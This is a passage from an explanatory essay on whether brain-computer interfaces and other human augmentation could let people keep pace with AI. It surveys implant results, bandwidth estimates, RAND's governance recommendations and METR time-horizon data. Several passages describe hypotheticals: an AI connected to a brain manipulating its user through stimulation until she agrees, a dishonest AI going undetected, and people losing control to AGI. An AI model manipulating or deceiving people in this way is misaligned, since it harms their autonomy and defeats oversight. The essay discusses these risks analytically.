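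An older worry is that partial progress toward brain emulation would help people build AI first. Engineers could use a rule for how the cortex stores memories, for example, in an AI design years before anyone could emulate a mouse, and they might not understand the rule or the system very well. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a more hopeful possibility, that AI modeled on the human brain would be easier to align with human values. So far, AI seems to have helped brain research more than the reverse. Brain maps became cheaper largely because AI took over much of the tracing that people used to do by hand, while the leading AI systems reached their present abilities without anyone having emulated a brain.

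Helm-Burger sees the slow progress toward brain emulation as an advantage because it leaves time to work out rules for digital people. The slow progress is also why he doesn't expect digital people to help during the dangerous early years of powerful AI, and he would fund AI safety before work on copying brains. Linking a living brain to a computer wouldn't require waiting for a new generation or making a complete map of the brain.

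## Joining brains to computers, 2017 to 2026

When the blogger Tim Urban asked Elon Musk why he had founded a company to connect brains to computers instead of one to improve people's genes, Musk said that genetics was too slow, because a child takes twenty years to grow up. The company was Neuralink, and Urban explained its purpose in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (2017). His explanation takes 36,400 words, according to MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It*, but the main argument is fairly short:

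1. People already depend on their devices so much that they are cyborgs. Someone who leaves her phone at home feels as if she has lost a limb. What makes her a cyborg is what she can do, and it doesn't matter which side of her skull the device is on.
2. Slow communication is what separates her from her devices. She has to squeeze her thoughts through two thumbs on a screen, which Musk compares to a "tiny straw".
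3. A direct link could be faster by several orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. An AI could then act as another layer of her brain, on top of the limbic system, which produces urges and emotions, and the cortex, which does most of her thinking. When the AI solved a problem, she would feel that she had solved it.
4. AI will far surpass human intelligence. If it stays separate from people, the best they can hope for is to live like house cats. If billions of people each have an AI layer of their own, their wishes will guide AI and they can keep one another in check.
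5. People should therefore build the link before anyone gets too far with superintelligent AI.

Musk didn't think this would solve everything. When Urban pointed out that computers would still think much faster than people, Musk answered that more bandwidth was at least "directionally correct". He expected people without disabilities to be able to use such a link in about eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027.

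Vinge had already described closer links with computers as a route to superhuman intelligence, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had long forecast that people would connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s. Later in 2017, the neuroscientist Christof Koch called for a crash programme to enhance human brains so that people could keep up with AI.

Musk's point about phones resembles Clark and Chalmers's argument that a Tetris player's button and her brain implant serve the same function. It also makes the rest of his case harder to argue, because if a phone in her hand is already as much a part of her as a chip in her head would be, surgery would give her only a faster connection. His case therefore depends on how much faster the connection could be and what she could do with the extra speed.

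### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. They measured information in bits, as Ashby did, and counted only the choices that matter to a task. For a typist, they would count which keys she hits but not how hard she hits them, because the extra force doesn't change the text.

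Written English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that makes ten characters, or about 10 bits, per second. Counting the space after each word as a sixth character gives an even simpler rule:

bits per second = words per minute × 6 ÷ 60 = words per minute ÷ 10

One brain implant reached 62 words a minute in 2023, which is about 6 bits per second. A person speaking at 150 words a minute sends about 15 bits per second.

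To find out whether thought is fast and only fingers and tongues are slow, Zheng and Meister looked at contests where people take in information first and use it later. In one, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised binary digits for five minutes took in only 5. Slow hands can't explain these low rates, which were achieved by some of the best performers in the world.

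Zheng and Meister's own survey includes higher figures for other tasks: 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) reports about 39 bits per second for speech if one counts its sounds, but about 13 if one counts its words. Ten is therefore a rough figure, and a critic could reasonably multiply it by four or five. Even then, it would be tiny compared with the 1.6 billion bits per second that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit.

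Urban's essay reproduces a graph by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf that gives a similar figure for human thinking, 30 bits per second. If that is right, a perfect link would carry someone's thoughts at about eight times the speed of typing on a phone and twice the speed of talking. That might be a welcome gain, but it is far smaller than the several orders of magnitude Musk hoped for.

Zheng and Meister think people overestimate how much their minds are doing. Someone could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as though she could do them all at once, but she does them one at a time. They call this overestimate "the Musk illusion", and predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through his implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

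According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the estimated limit seems to apply to deliberate thinking but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system. This is a fair objection to a claim about everything the brain does, but it helps Musk less, because he wanted people to think with an AI. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) also quotes Sauerbrei as calling the findings on conscious tasks "airtight".

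### Why a faster link may not speed up thought

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that "bandwidth" can refer to several quantities that need not grow together. One is how many brain signals a device can record. Another is how many different brain states a program can recognise from those signals. A third, which matters most to the user, is how much she can choose, confirm and express. A device with ten times as many electrodes records more signals and will probably make fewer mistakes about what she is trying to say, but it doesn't increase how much she has to say.

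The extra electrodes may still be worth having. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes brain implants, compares them to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the number is only a few characters long.

Jiang also uses a Rubik's cube to explain the low rate of human behaviour. A skilled player makes a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn next, while her trained fingers, spinal cord, sense of touch and the cube's mechanism handle the details. Conversation is similar, because a few words can convey a great deal to someone who already knows the situation. An implant could carry out each decision sooner and more reliably, but the player would still have to make the next one.

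Suppose the landlord thinks for eight minutes about what to plant, then spends three minutes typing a 100-word instruction to her agent on a phone. An instant link would cut the total from 11 minutes to eight, making her about 1.4 times as fast. Dictating the instruction at 150 words a minute would cut it to less than nine minutes without an operation. Amdahl's law limits the gain, as it did in the software review, but here her own thinking is the part nobody can shorten.

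Jiang also argues from evolution. Mammals' brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, but the rhythms of their activity have kept almost the same timing. One possible reason is that muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals, so a brain that ran much faster would be out of step with its body. If so, it would be surprising to find intentions running thousands of times faster than anyone can speak. The argument is suggestive at best, and Jiang acknowledges that the existing measurements all come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so nobody knows how much faster the mind might go without such a body.

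### What words leave out

Musk also wanted a direct link for a reason that didn't depend on speed alone. He said that people have to compress their thoughts into words, and that their listeners then have to guess what they meant. He could picture a bouquet clearly, for example, but would need a lot of words to give anyone even a rough idea of it. He thought a direct link would let two people share the concept itself.

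A bouquet is hard to describe, but someone who imagines one may also have less detail in mind than she thinks. Zheng and Meister mention a party game in which guests close their eyes and try to describe the room they were just looking at, and usually do badly. Someone imagining a bouquet might likewise be unable to say how many roses it contains. If a program turned her brain signals into a sharp picture, it would probably have to invent the number, as an image generator does when given a short description. An experimenter could test how much detail she had in mind by showing her several similar bouquets and asking her to pick out her own.

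Angle's reply to Zheng and Meister is about experience. He imagines a carnival game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and into the right hoop when a dog appears. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, so a paralysed player could take part by telling a robot "left" or "right", but the player would miss nearly everything that makes the game fun. Angle calculates that even a crude description of a person's posture, with ten possible positions for each of 14 groups of joints, updated ten times a second, takes about 465 bits per second.

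The disagreement has practical consequences for blind people. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on the technology, patients with electrodes implanted in their eyes all remained legally blind, and they recommend a device that describes the scene aloud. Angle agrees that spoken descriptions are probably more useful for now, but adds that someone who wants to see her children's faces again won't be satisfied with a description. He sells implants, so he has a financial interest in this conclusion, but it seems right. However, it supports giving people richer experiences, which would not necessarily help them understand or direct an AI.

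A link would be most useful if it could send understanding into the brain. Urban and the writer Ramez Naam distinguished four levels of access to knowledge in the cloud. At the first, a person asks for a fact and sees the answer as text in her mind's eye. At the second, she asks and then knows the answer as if she had remembered it. At the third, she knows the fact as soon as she wants it and can't tell whether it came from her own memory. At the fourth, she can download *Moby Dick* and have opinions about its themes as if she had read it. Naam thought the fourth level would take a very long time to reach, if it ever came.

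That is a problem for anyone hoping to keep pace by this route, because checking an AI's plan requires the highest level of understanding. A person who sees the plan in her mind's eye still has to read it. Physical skills may be just as hard to transfer. Jiang points out that copying a pianist's brain activity into another person wouldn't make that person a pianist, because the pattern would have to suit the recipient's own hands, muscles and past practice. Stimulating the brain might still help people learn faster. Urban mentions experiments in which rats learned two or three times as fast, but people who learned at that rate would still have to study.

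### What implants have done for paralysed people

Most of the evidence about implants comes from people who have lost the ability to speak or move. Someone with a motor nerve disease may know exactly what she wants to say but be unable to control her mouth well enough to say it. When she tries to speak, the part of her brain that controls movement still produces signals for the muscles. Electrodes record those signals, software matches them to speech sounds, and AI assembles the sounds into words and sentences. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes the first participant in a trial of Paradromics' implant, a 68-year-old from Michigan, who used it to say that autumn was her favourite season.

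In 2023, Willett and colleagues decoded a patient's attempted speech at 62 words a minute. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review, notes that their program got 23.8 per cent of the words wrong when choosing from a vocabulary of 125,000. Another system that year reached 78 words a minute with 25 per cent errors. In 2024, Card and colleagues reported 97.5 per cent accuracy over more than eight months, also with a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

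Their participant, Casey Harrell, is a climate campaigner with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) who has continued to use his implant at home. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) reports that over nearly two years he used it for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present and kept a full-time job. He produced 1,960,163 words at an average of 56 a minute. He rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct, and in formal tests more than 99 per cent of the words were right. According to The Compute Optimist's *AI Is Helping People With Paralysis Reclaim Their Voices*, he had typed about 6.3 words a minute with head movements, so the implant made him about nine times as fast.

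Another kind of implant lets people type by trying to move their fingers over an imaginary keyboard. The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type* reports that the faster of two users reached 110 characters a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. The accuracy is more impressive than the speed, which the article says rivals that of able-bodied typists but is only about 18 words a minute.

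The table compares these results with what healthy people can do. The speeds for smartphone typing and conversation come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, but the conversation range also includes the 150 words a minute used above. The bit rates are based on the rule of six characters a word and don't account for mistakes, which lower the real rate.

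| Person and method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Harrell, typing with head movements | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Finger-typing implant, faster user | 18 | 1.8 |
| Healthy person typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3.6 |
| Harrell, speech implant at home | 56 | 5.6 |
| Speech implant of Willett and colleagues | 62 | 6.2 |
| Fastest speech implant of 2023 | 78 | 7.8 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 12 |
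| Ordinary conversation | 150 to 160 | 15 to 16 |

Implants have clearly restored an ability that these people had lost. Harrell communicates faster than someone typing on a phone but only about a third as fast as someone talking, so whether the implants match healthy people depends on the comparison. None of these implants lets a user do more than a healthy person can. A healthy person who used Harrell's implant instead of speaking would need brain surgery and would communicate more slowly.

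The fastest of these results is from 2023. Since then, researchers have mainly made the implants more accurate and easier to use without help. The results come from different patients doing different tasks, so they don't prove that speed has stopped improving. But it may be hard to make implants that detect attempts to speak much faster than speech itself.

Harrell's figures also give a rough idea of how much a faster link might add. At 56 words a minute, his 1.96 million words would have taken about 580 of the 3,800 hours he used the implant, or 15 per cent. He presumably spent much of the rest moving the cursor, reading, listening and deciding what to say. Doubling his speed would have saved about 290 hours. It would probably also help him beyond the time saved, because people may not wait for a slow speaker to finish, but most of his day would go at the same pace as before.

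### From patients to customers

Very few people have used such devices. k4i's *Neural Implants*, citing an April 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, says that interfaces have read and decoded the brain signals of fewer than 70 people worldwide. The 2087 Report's newsletter *the year humans started merging with machines* says that Neuralink had 21 patients by January 2026. Both figures are second-hand, but both suggest that the technology is still in small trials. Speech implants still need a lot of equipment and specialist support, according to *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026).

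Musk's forecast for healthy users therefore looks too optimistic, though the ten years he gave are not quite over. MIT Technology Review responded in 2017 that "it's not going to happen", which has been the better prediction so far.

OpenAI has nevertheless invested in Merge Labs, another company that hopes to connect brains to AI. A US commission on biotechnology, NSCEB (2026), reports that in March 2026 China became the first country to approve an implantable interface for commercial use. The commission worries that the United States is losing its lead, and lists enhancing soldiers and training AI on brain data among the possible uses of interfaces. Training AI on brain data would improve the AI as well as the person, so better interfaces wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap between them.

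RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), which the Centre for Future Generations published in October, examines what would happen if interfaces began to augment people. It found that, despite the marketing, no commercially available device had yet shown robust augmentation beyond normal human abilities in real use. The finding excludes research implants like Harrell's, but the results for speech give no reason to think that including them would change it.

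The report draws on published research and interviews with technical and legal experts. RAND and its partners also held two workshops on how to distinguish augmentation from treatment, rehabilitation and optimisation. They concluded that regulators don't always need to make this distinction. The problems depend more on how and where people use a device, what others expect of them, and who bears the risks, has control and gets the opportunities. For example, a headband that measures attention might help one person recover from a stroke but let another person's employer monitor her all day.

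RAND makes nine recommendations:

- Regulate by use as well as by technology.
- Protect people's right to refuse.
- Deal with unequal access early.
- Protect data from people's brains.
- Promote devices whose effects can be reversed.
- Hold someone accountable for a device throughout its life.
- Coordinate regulators within and between countries.
- Monitor how the technology develops.
- Consider what society will accept.

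Separate laws already cover some of this. Health regulators can judge whether an implant is safe, for instance, and employment law covers what a company may demand of its staff. RAND found that no single set of rules was enough, and that none dealt well with three problems: coercion in competitive settings, control of brain data, and accountability over a device's lifetime. Accountability is already a practical problem, since some blind people have eye implants from companies that no longer exist.

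The right to refuse may be the hardest to protect, because of the competitive pressure that Samuel Butler's attacker described. If an implant made lawyers twice as productive, a firm could promote the lawyers who produced the most without ordering anyone to have the operation. A law against forced implants wouldn't prevent this, and it would be very strange to ban firms from rewarding good work. No such implant exists yet, so regulators have time to think about the problem.

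### Letting an AI write to the brain

Speech implants read signals from the brain but don't send any back. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses into the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and according to k4i, more than 200,000 people have received it. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes systems in which AI would adjust the stimulation by itself. This could be good for a patient with a tremor, because the device has one narrow purpose and she can tell if the shaking gets worse.

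Merging with an AI would require much broader access. Urban warned that a hacker who could put information into someone's brain might change her thoughts, her vote or even what she wanted to do, and that she might never find out. He expected a large "brain security" industry to develop, and thought the benefits would outweigh the harm, as they have with most technologies.

Urban worried mainly about human attackers, but the AI itself could be the attacker. Musk wanted the link partly because a separate AI might turn on people. Connecting such an AI directly to anyone's brain seems unwise, because it could do more damage there than through a screen. And if people already have good reason to trust an AI, they don't need to merge with it to be safe.

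Musk answered that a closely integrated AI wouldn't be a separate thing with its own aims. He compared its relationship with the cortex to the cortex's relationship with the limbic system. But closely connected systems can still conflict. Urban gives the example of someone whose limbic system drives her to eat a ninth sweet in a row against the judgement of another part of her brain, even though the two parts have been connected all her life. In Musk's comparison, the cortex also takes the place of the limbic system, so everything the person now thinks of as her better judgement would become the simpler part that a more intelligent layer has to manage.

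A link that worked very well would also make the AI harder to check. Someone reading a screen knows the words came from a machine and can decide whether to believe them. If Naam's user can't tell a downloaded fact from a memory, nothing prompts her to make that decision. She would trust the fact as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook, so a dishonest AI would be almost impossible to catch.

The AI might also learn a lot about her. Musk assured Urban that nobody could read a person's thoughts unless she willed it. But Jiang expects that a device that records enough brain activity could detect moods, tiredness, and words that someone considered saying but didn't. An AI that could see her reactions and stimulate her brain could keep trying different approaches until she agreed with it. The billions of other merged people who are supposed to keep one another in check might not protect her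 either. If most of them used the same company's AI, one bad update could affect them all.

Engineers could reduce these risks by building links that only read from the brain, or that send back only a few signals the user can easily recognise, such as the feeling of a tap on the arm. They could also give the user a switch that cuts the connection. But all these precautions keep the AI separate from the user, and Musk's plan was to remove that separation.

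## Whether augmentation can come soon enough, 2023 to 2026

Even a safe and useful brain link would have to arrive before AI had left its users far behind. *We have to Upgrade*, a LessWrong post from 2023, treats augmentation as a race against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Its argument goes like this:

1. AGI seems inevitable.
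2. People as they are now will lose control soon after it arrives, because a machine that is really intelligent isn't just another tool.
3. AGI is unlikely to stay aligned with what people care about, since it will be alien to them, far smarter than they are, and still changing.
4. Even if people do keep control, they aren't wise enough to have so much power, and the awful ones will do awful things with far more leverage.
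5. So people can have a good future only if they become superintelligent too.

The post's author guessed that an upgrade would take about 15 years and that people would keep control for about six years, three or four until AGI and another two or three after it. Counting from 2023, people would lose control in about 2029 and get their upgrade in about 2038. The author wanted to close this gap with more money and researchers for brain-computer interfaces and slower progress in AI.

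The fourth premise also counts against the conclusion, because if awful people would be dangerous with very powerful AI, they would be dangerous with very powerful brains too, as Vinge had warned thirty years earlier. The author therefore wanted technology that would make people wiser and less fearful as well as cleverer, but admitted being unsure how it would work.

Some commenters thought even 15 years was far too hopeful. One gave the estimate essentially no chance of being right, reasoning that researchers would need about 15 years even if they already had a prototype that made chimpanzees much cleverer, because they would still have to adapt it for people and test it properly. They have no such prototype. Another commenter, who had left a neuroscience doctorate partly because universities put so many obstacles in the way of research on enhancing healthy people, thought people would need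 about 20 more years before they lost control of AGI. This commenter also thought extra effort would lengthen that delay more easily than it would shorten the research.

### Buterin's case for merging

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, also wants people to merge with their machines, though he is much less gloomy about AI. In his essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, he favoured rapid progress in most technologies but more caution with AI.

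Buterin argued that somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, unless a world government becomes powerful enough to stop every small group with a few processors. He thought people working their tools by hand could not match such an AI, however many of them cooperated, so they would have to integrate with computers much more deeply. He would start with brain-computer interfaces, which might cut the time each exchange with a machine takes from seconds to milliseconds. Later, people might improve their brains biologically, and eventually copy their minds into computers.

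On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, Buterin told Rob Wiblin why he would want people to augment themselves even if AI neither killed anyone nor kept a dictator in power. AI would still improve quickly while people improved slowly, he argued, so people would end up as pets, with no say in what happens next. If any competition remained, the side that handed all its decisions to machines would win. He concluded that if a superintelligence is going to run the world, it had better be a human one. He admitted that he could be totally wrong about how to get there, and thought people should explore about ten different routes.

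Wiblin thought that dangerous AGI might well arrive within five or ten years, before the interfaces were ready. He also doubted that the hybrid would be competitive even if it did arrive in time. Someone who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible could build a plane, or could build a machine around a bird and let the bird do some of the work, but the bird would only slow the machine down. Companies and countries that adopt AI to keep up with their rivals would have the same reason to drop the human part later.

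Buterin answered that intelligence, unlike flight, is hard to specify. Success among people often depends on politics, including deceiving others and detecting deception, and people evolved to be good at that. He added that engineers are already building AI around human intelligence by training it on vast amounts of text and video that people made.

The reply about training shows that human knowledge is useful to an AI, but not that the AI needs a living person attached to it, since its developer can train it on books without further help from their writers. The point about politics is better, because what other people want keeps changing and an AI can't learn all of it from old books. But an AI can learn about people by talking to them. Buterin accepted that competition might defeat the hybrid in the long run, even in a world of copied human minds.

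He also had a political reason for building interfaces. If the field attracted billions of dollars, its investors and engineers would have an incentive to argue that AI kept separate from people is the wrong kind. Most people who make money from AI now have no such incentive. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses a more ordinary precaution, that people keep learning and thinking for themselves as AI improves.

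### A few weeks or months

Carl Shulman, who had estimated the likely gains from embryo selection with Nick Bostrom, replied to the 2023 post in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (Shulman, 2023). He accepted that enhancing people on a large scale before AGI could help. But he didn't expect much enhancement by then, and thought it would let people keep up with AGI for no more than "a few weeks or months". He argued that AI research would keep improving the AI while the human brain stayed much the same, so a person joined to an AI would in effect become an AI system with a small human component.

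Shulman also thought that a faster connection would not address the main problem, which is how slowly people think. He pointed out that an advanced AGI could quickly develop better methods of enhancement, such as brain emulation. In that case, the big upgrades would come after AGI, and people would have to trust the AGI to make them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare augmented people to cyborg horses in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers could in principle build a part-mechanical horse that keeps up with the fastest racing car, but that nobody in 1908 could have built one to compete with the Ford Model T. Even with a head start of two to twenty years, they say, horse engineers would have lost, because a fast car is much easier to make than a fast cyborg horse.

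They also doubt that an interface will soon beat reading from a screen, because it would have to transfer understanding as well as information. Even a person who could control ten computers with her mind would be competing with an AI that could control a million computers and work ten thousand times faster.

The horse comparison assumes that AI will improve much sooner than people can, but it isn't evidence for that. Some of the evidence that people will improve slowly is fairly strong, since the best speech implants are still slower than talking, and children chosen as embryos today won't be adults until the 2040s. The assumption also depends on how fast AI is improving.

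### How long would a tenfold gain last?

The best-known measurements of AI progress come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It reports a "time horizon" for each system, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the system's predicted chance of success is one half.

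These horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts them at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR then began to run out of hard tasks. The suite it introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

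On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

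Estimates of how long the horizon takes to double depend on which models they include. METR's older estimate was seven months, while the recent reports give about four months and 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling about every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold (doubling about every 7.6 months) before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of their computing budgets spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. If the November figure is right, that slowdown hasn't happened yet.

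Suppose an upgrade suddenly made people ten times as capable, and AI kept improving at its present rate of one doubling every four months. A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings, because three doublings multiply capability by eight and a third of another brings it to about ten. AI would therefore make the same gain in about 13 months. The table shows how long AI would take to match gains of different sizes. It is this reference's illustration, not a forecast by METR.

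| One-off gain for people | Doublings | If AI doubles every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 | 4 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 12 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 24 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 36 months | 40 months | 70 months |

A hundredfold gain would let people keep pace for only twice as long as a tenfold one. To keep pace permanently, they would need another tenfold gain every 13 months, and no proposed method of augmentation offers anything close to that.

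The gains from augmentation last longer in the table than Shulman suggested. For a tenfold gain to last only three months, AI would have to double every 27 days. He presumably assumed a much smaller gain or much faster progress, since he was writing about a period when AGI would be doing AI research.

Progress may already have begun to speed up for that reason. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as measured by an internal index of benchmark scores. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that METR's overall estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, with about 80 per cent of it attributed to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If the doubling time of horizons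 fell from four months to two, AI would catch up with a tenfold gain for people in less than seven months.

Readers can't check METR's reasoning about the cause, because Anthropic redacted much of it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay on the writer Ramez Naam's website, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

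### What time horizons leave out

Time horizon is only a rough stand-in for ability. METR's main suite is mostly self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. The people whose times set the scale know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who already knew the code might be much quicker. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks don't involve other people and rarely penalize mistakes, and that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample.

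The measurements are also very noisy near the top. Lee points out that METR's 95 per cent range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a 13-fold spread for a single model, which is larger than the tenfold gain in the example.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic problem. No measure of AI ability has equal steps, in the way that a degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks. So nobody can say that a tenfold longer horizon makes an AI ten times as capable, or that it matches a tenfold gain in a person. A woman who thought ten times as fast could do a week's work in half a day, but she might be no better at problems she had never been able to solve.

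AI systems' judgement seems to be improving more slowly than their ability to do checkable tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for human-machine teams because judgement is much of what people hope to keep contributing.

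The essay on Naam's website argues that the charts are badly misleading about real work. It uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, it estimates that AI can do tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

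If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would give people only about 20 months, the time AI takes to double five times. Slower progress on real tasks would help them far more. The essay reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the charts predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, and the tasks people choose to give an AI may get harder as it improves. But if AI is improving at real work much more slowly, the race is less hopeless than the table suggests.

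### If the car gets faster, so does the driver

A supporter of the extension view could say that Yudkowsky and Soares should compare people to the driver of the Model T, who moved as fast as the car, and not to the horses it left behind. On this view, better AI also improves the extended person, so a race between people and AI makes no more sense than one between a driver and her car.

This is a fair reply while the car needs a driver. A simple model from economics helps to show what changes when it needs her less. Let *H* be what the person puts in and *A* what the AI puts in, with equal weight on each:

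output = (½ *H*ᵖ + ½ *A*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* describes how easily one can replace the other. If *p* is between 0 and 1, they are fairly good substitutes, as when the landlord and her agent can each draw up a planting plan. They are complements if *p* is negative, as when the agent plans the work but can do nothing useful until the landlord tells it which fields drain badly.

The human share, *H*ᵖ/(*H*ᵖ + *A*ᵖ), measures how much the result depends on the person at the margin. With a share of 50 per cent, a 1 per cent improvement in the person raises output by about half a per cent. The table keeps the human input at 1 while the AI improves. It is again this reference's own illustration, not an estimate.

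| AI input | Output with substitutes (*p* = 0.5) | Human share | Output with strong complements (*p* = −1) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 24% | 1.82 | 91% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 9% | 1.98 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 1% | 2.00 | 99.99% |

With substitutes, the supporter is right that the extended person gains. When the AI input reaches 100, she and the AI together produce 30 times what they did before. But her own part matters less as the AI input grows. If an upgrade doubled her abilities at that point, output would rise by only 8 per cent. If she left instead, output would fall by 17 per cent, and once the AI input had reached 10,000 it would fall by only 2 per cent. A firm might well accept a 2 per cent loss to save her wages or avoid waiting for her, and she would then be left behind like Wiblin's bird.

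With strong complements, her share rises to 99 per cent because her work limits output. However good the AI becomes, output never goes above 2, much as the software job in the earlier example could never go more than five times faster while a person reviewed it. Doubling her abilities would now nearly double output, so augmentation would be most valuable in this case, but a firm would also gain most from finding a way to do without her.

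The model treats *p* as fixed, although engineers can change it. Once the agent can measure drainage itself, the landlord's share can drop from 99 per cent to 9 per cent. Something similar happened to chess players as chess engines improved. People who rely on complementing AI therefore have to guess correctly which of their abilities it will be slow to acquire.

People can also have a high share without having control. Butler's stoker was a strong complement to his engine, but he didn't decide where it went.

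### Better decisions while people still make them

Shulman, Yudkowsky and Soares think augmented people might be clever enough to avoid building a dangerous superintelligent AI, even if they can't keep up with one. Shulman thought enhancement would have to help mainly by improving early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity should be augmenting people because smarter people might find a solution nobody has thought of yet.

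This is a much easier target, because an enhanced researcher only has to understand something important sooner than anyone otherwise would have, even if she can't match AI. The benefit would also last, since if in 2035 she found a reliable way to align AI, it would still work after machines had overtaken her.

One supporter of brain-computer interfaces argued on LessWrong in May 2026 that companies should aim to create a few people three to six standard deviations beyond today's most capable thinkers. One of them might be persuasive enough to negotiate a pause in AI development, and another might turn corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, into mathematics that engineers could use. The supporter thought that without such people, civilisation would not produce an alignment method that worked for superintelligence.

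The technology for this doesn't exist. The same supporter estimates that it would need a few hundred million connections to the brain, whereas current implants have at most a few thousand. Investors pay for devices that restore lost abilities, which need far fewer connections. A device with so many would probably also need cables and cooling pipes coming out of the user's head, and a regulator seems unlikely to approve that for a healthy person. Even the standard deviations are doubtful, because nobody knows what an ability that far outside the human range would look like, or whether persuasion and mathematics would improve together.

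Shulman had doubted that any interface could do so much for an adult, because much of the difference between people's abilities arises while their brains are developing. He saw a more modest use that would not require anyone to become smarter. If interfaces could reliably detect lies, the leaders of the United States and China could each check that the other was telling the truth about a treaty on AGI, though both would have to let a rival inspect their brains.

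Enhancement could also backfire. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that AI researchers might be the first to use any partial results from work on interfaces, a worry others have about brain emulation. An enhanced person might also prefer to build AI faster, since companies would presumably pay her very well for it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call augmentation a wonderful area of research but no substitute for halting AI research and development.

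### Buying time

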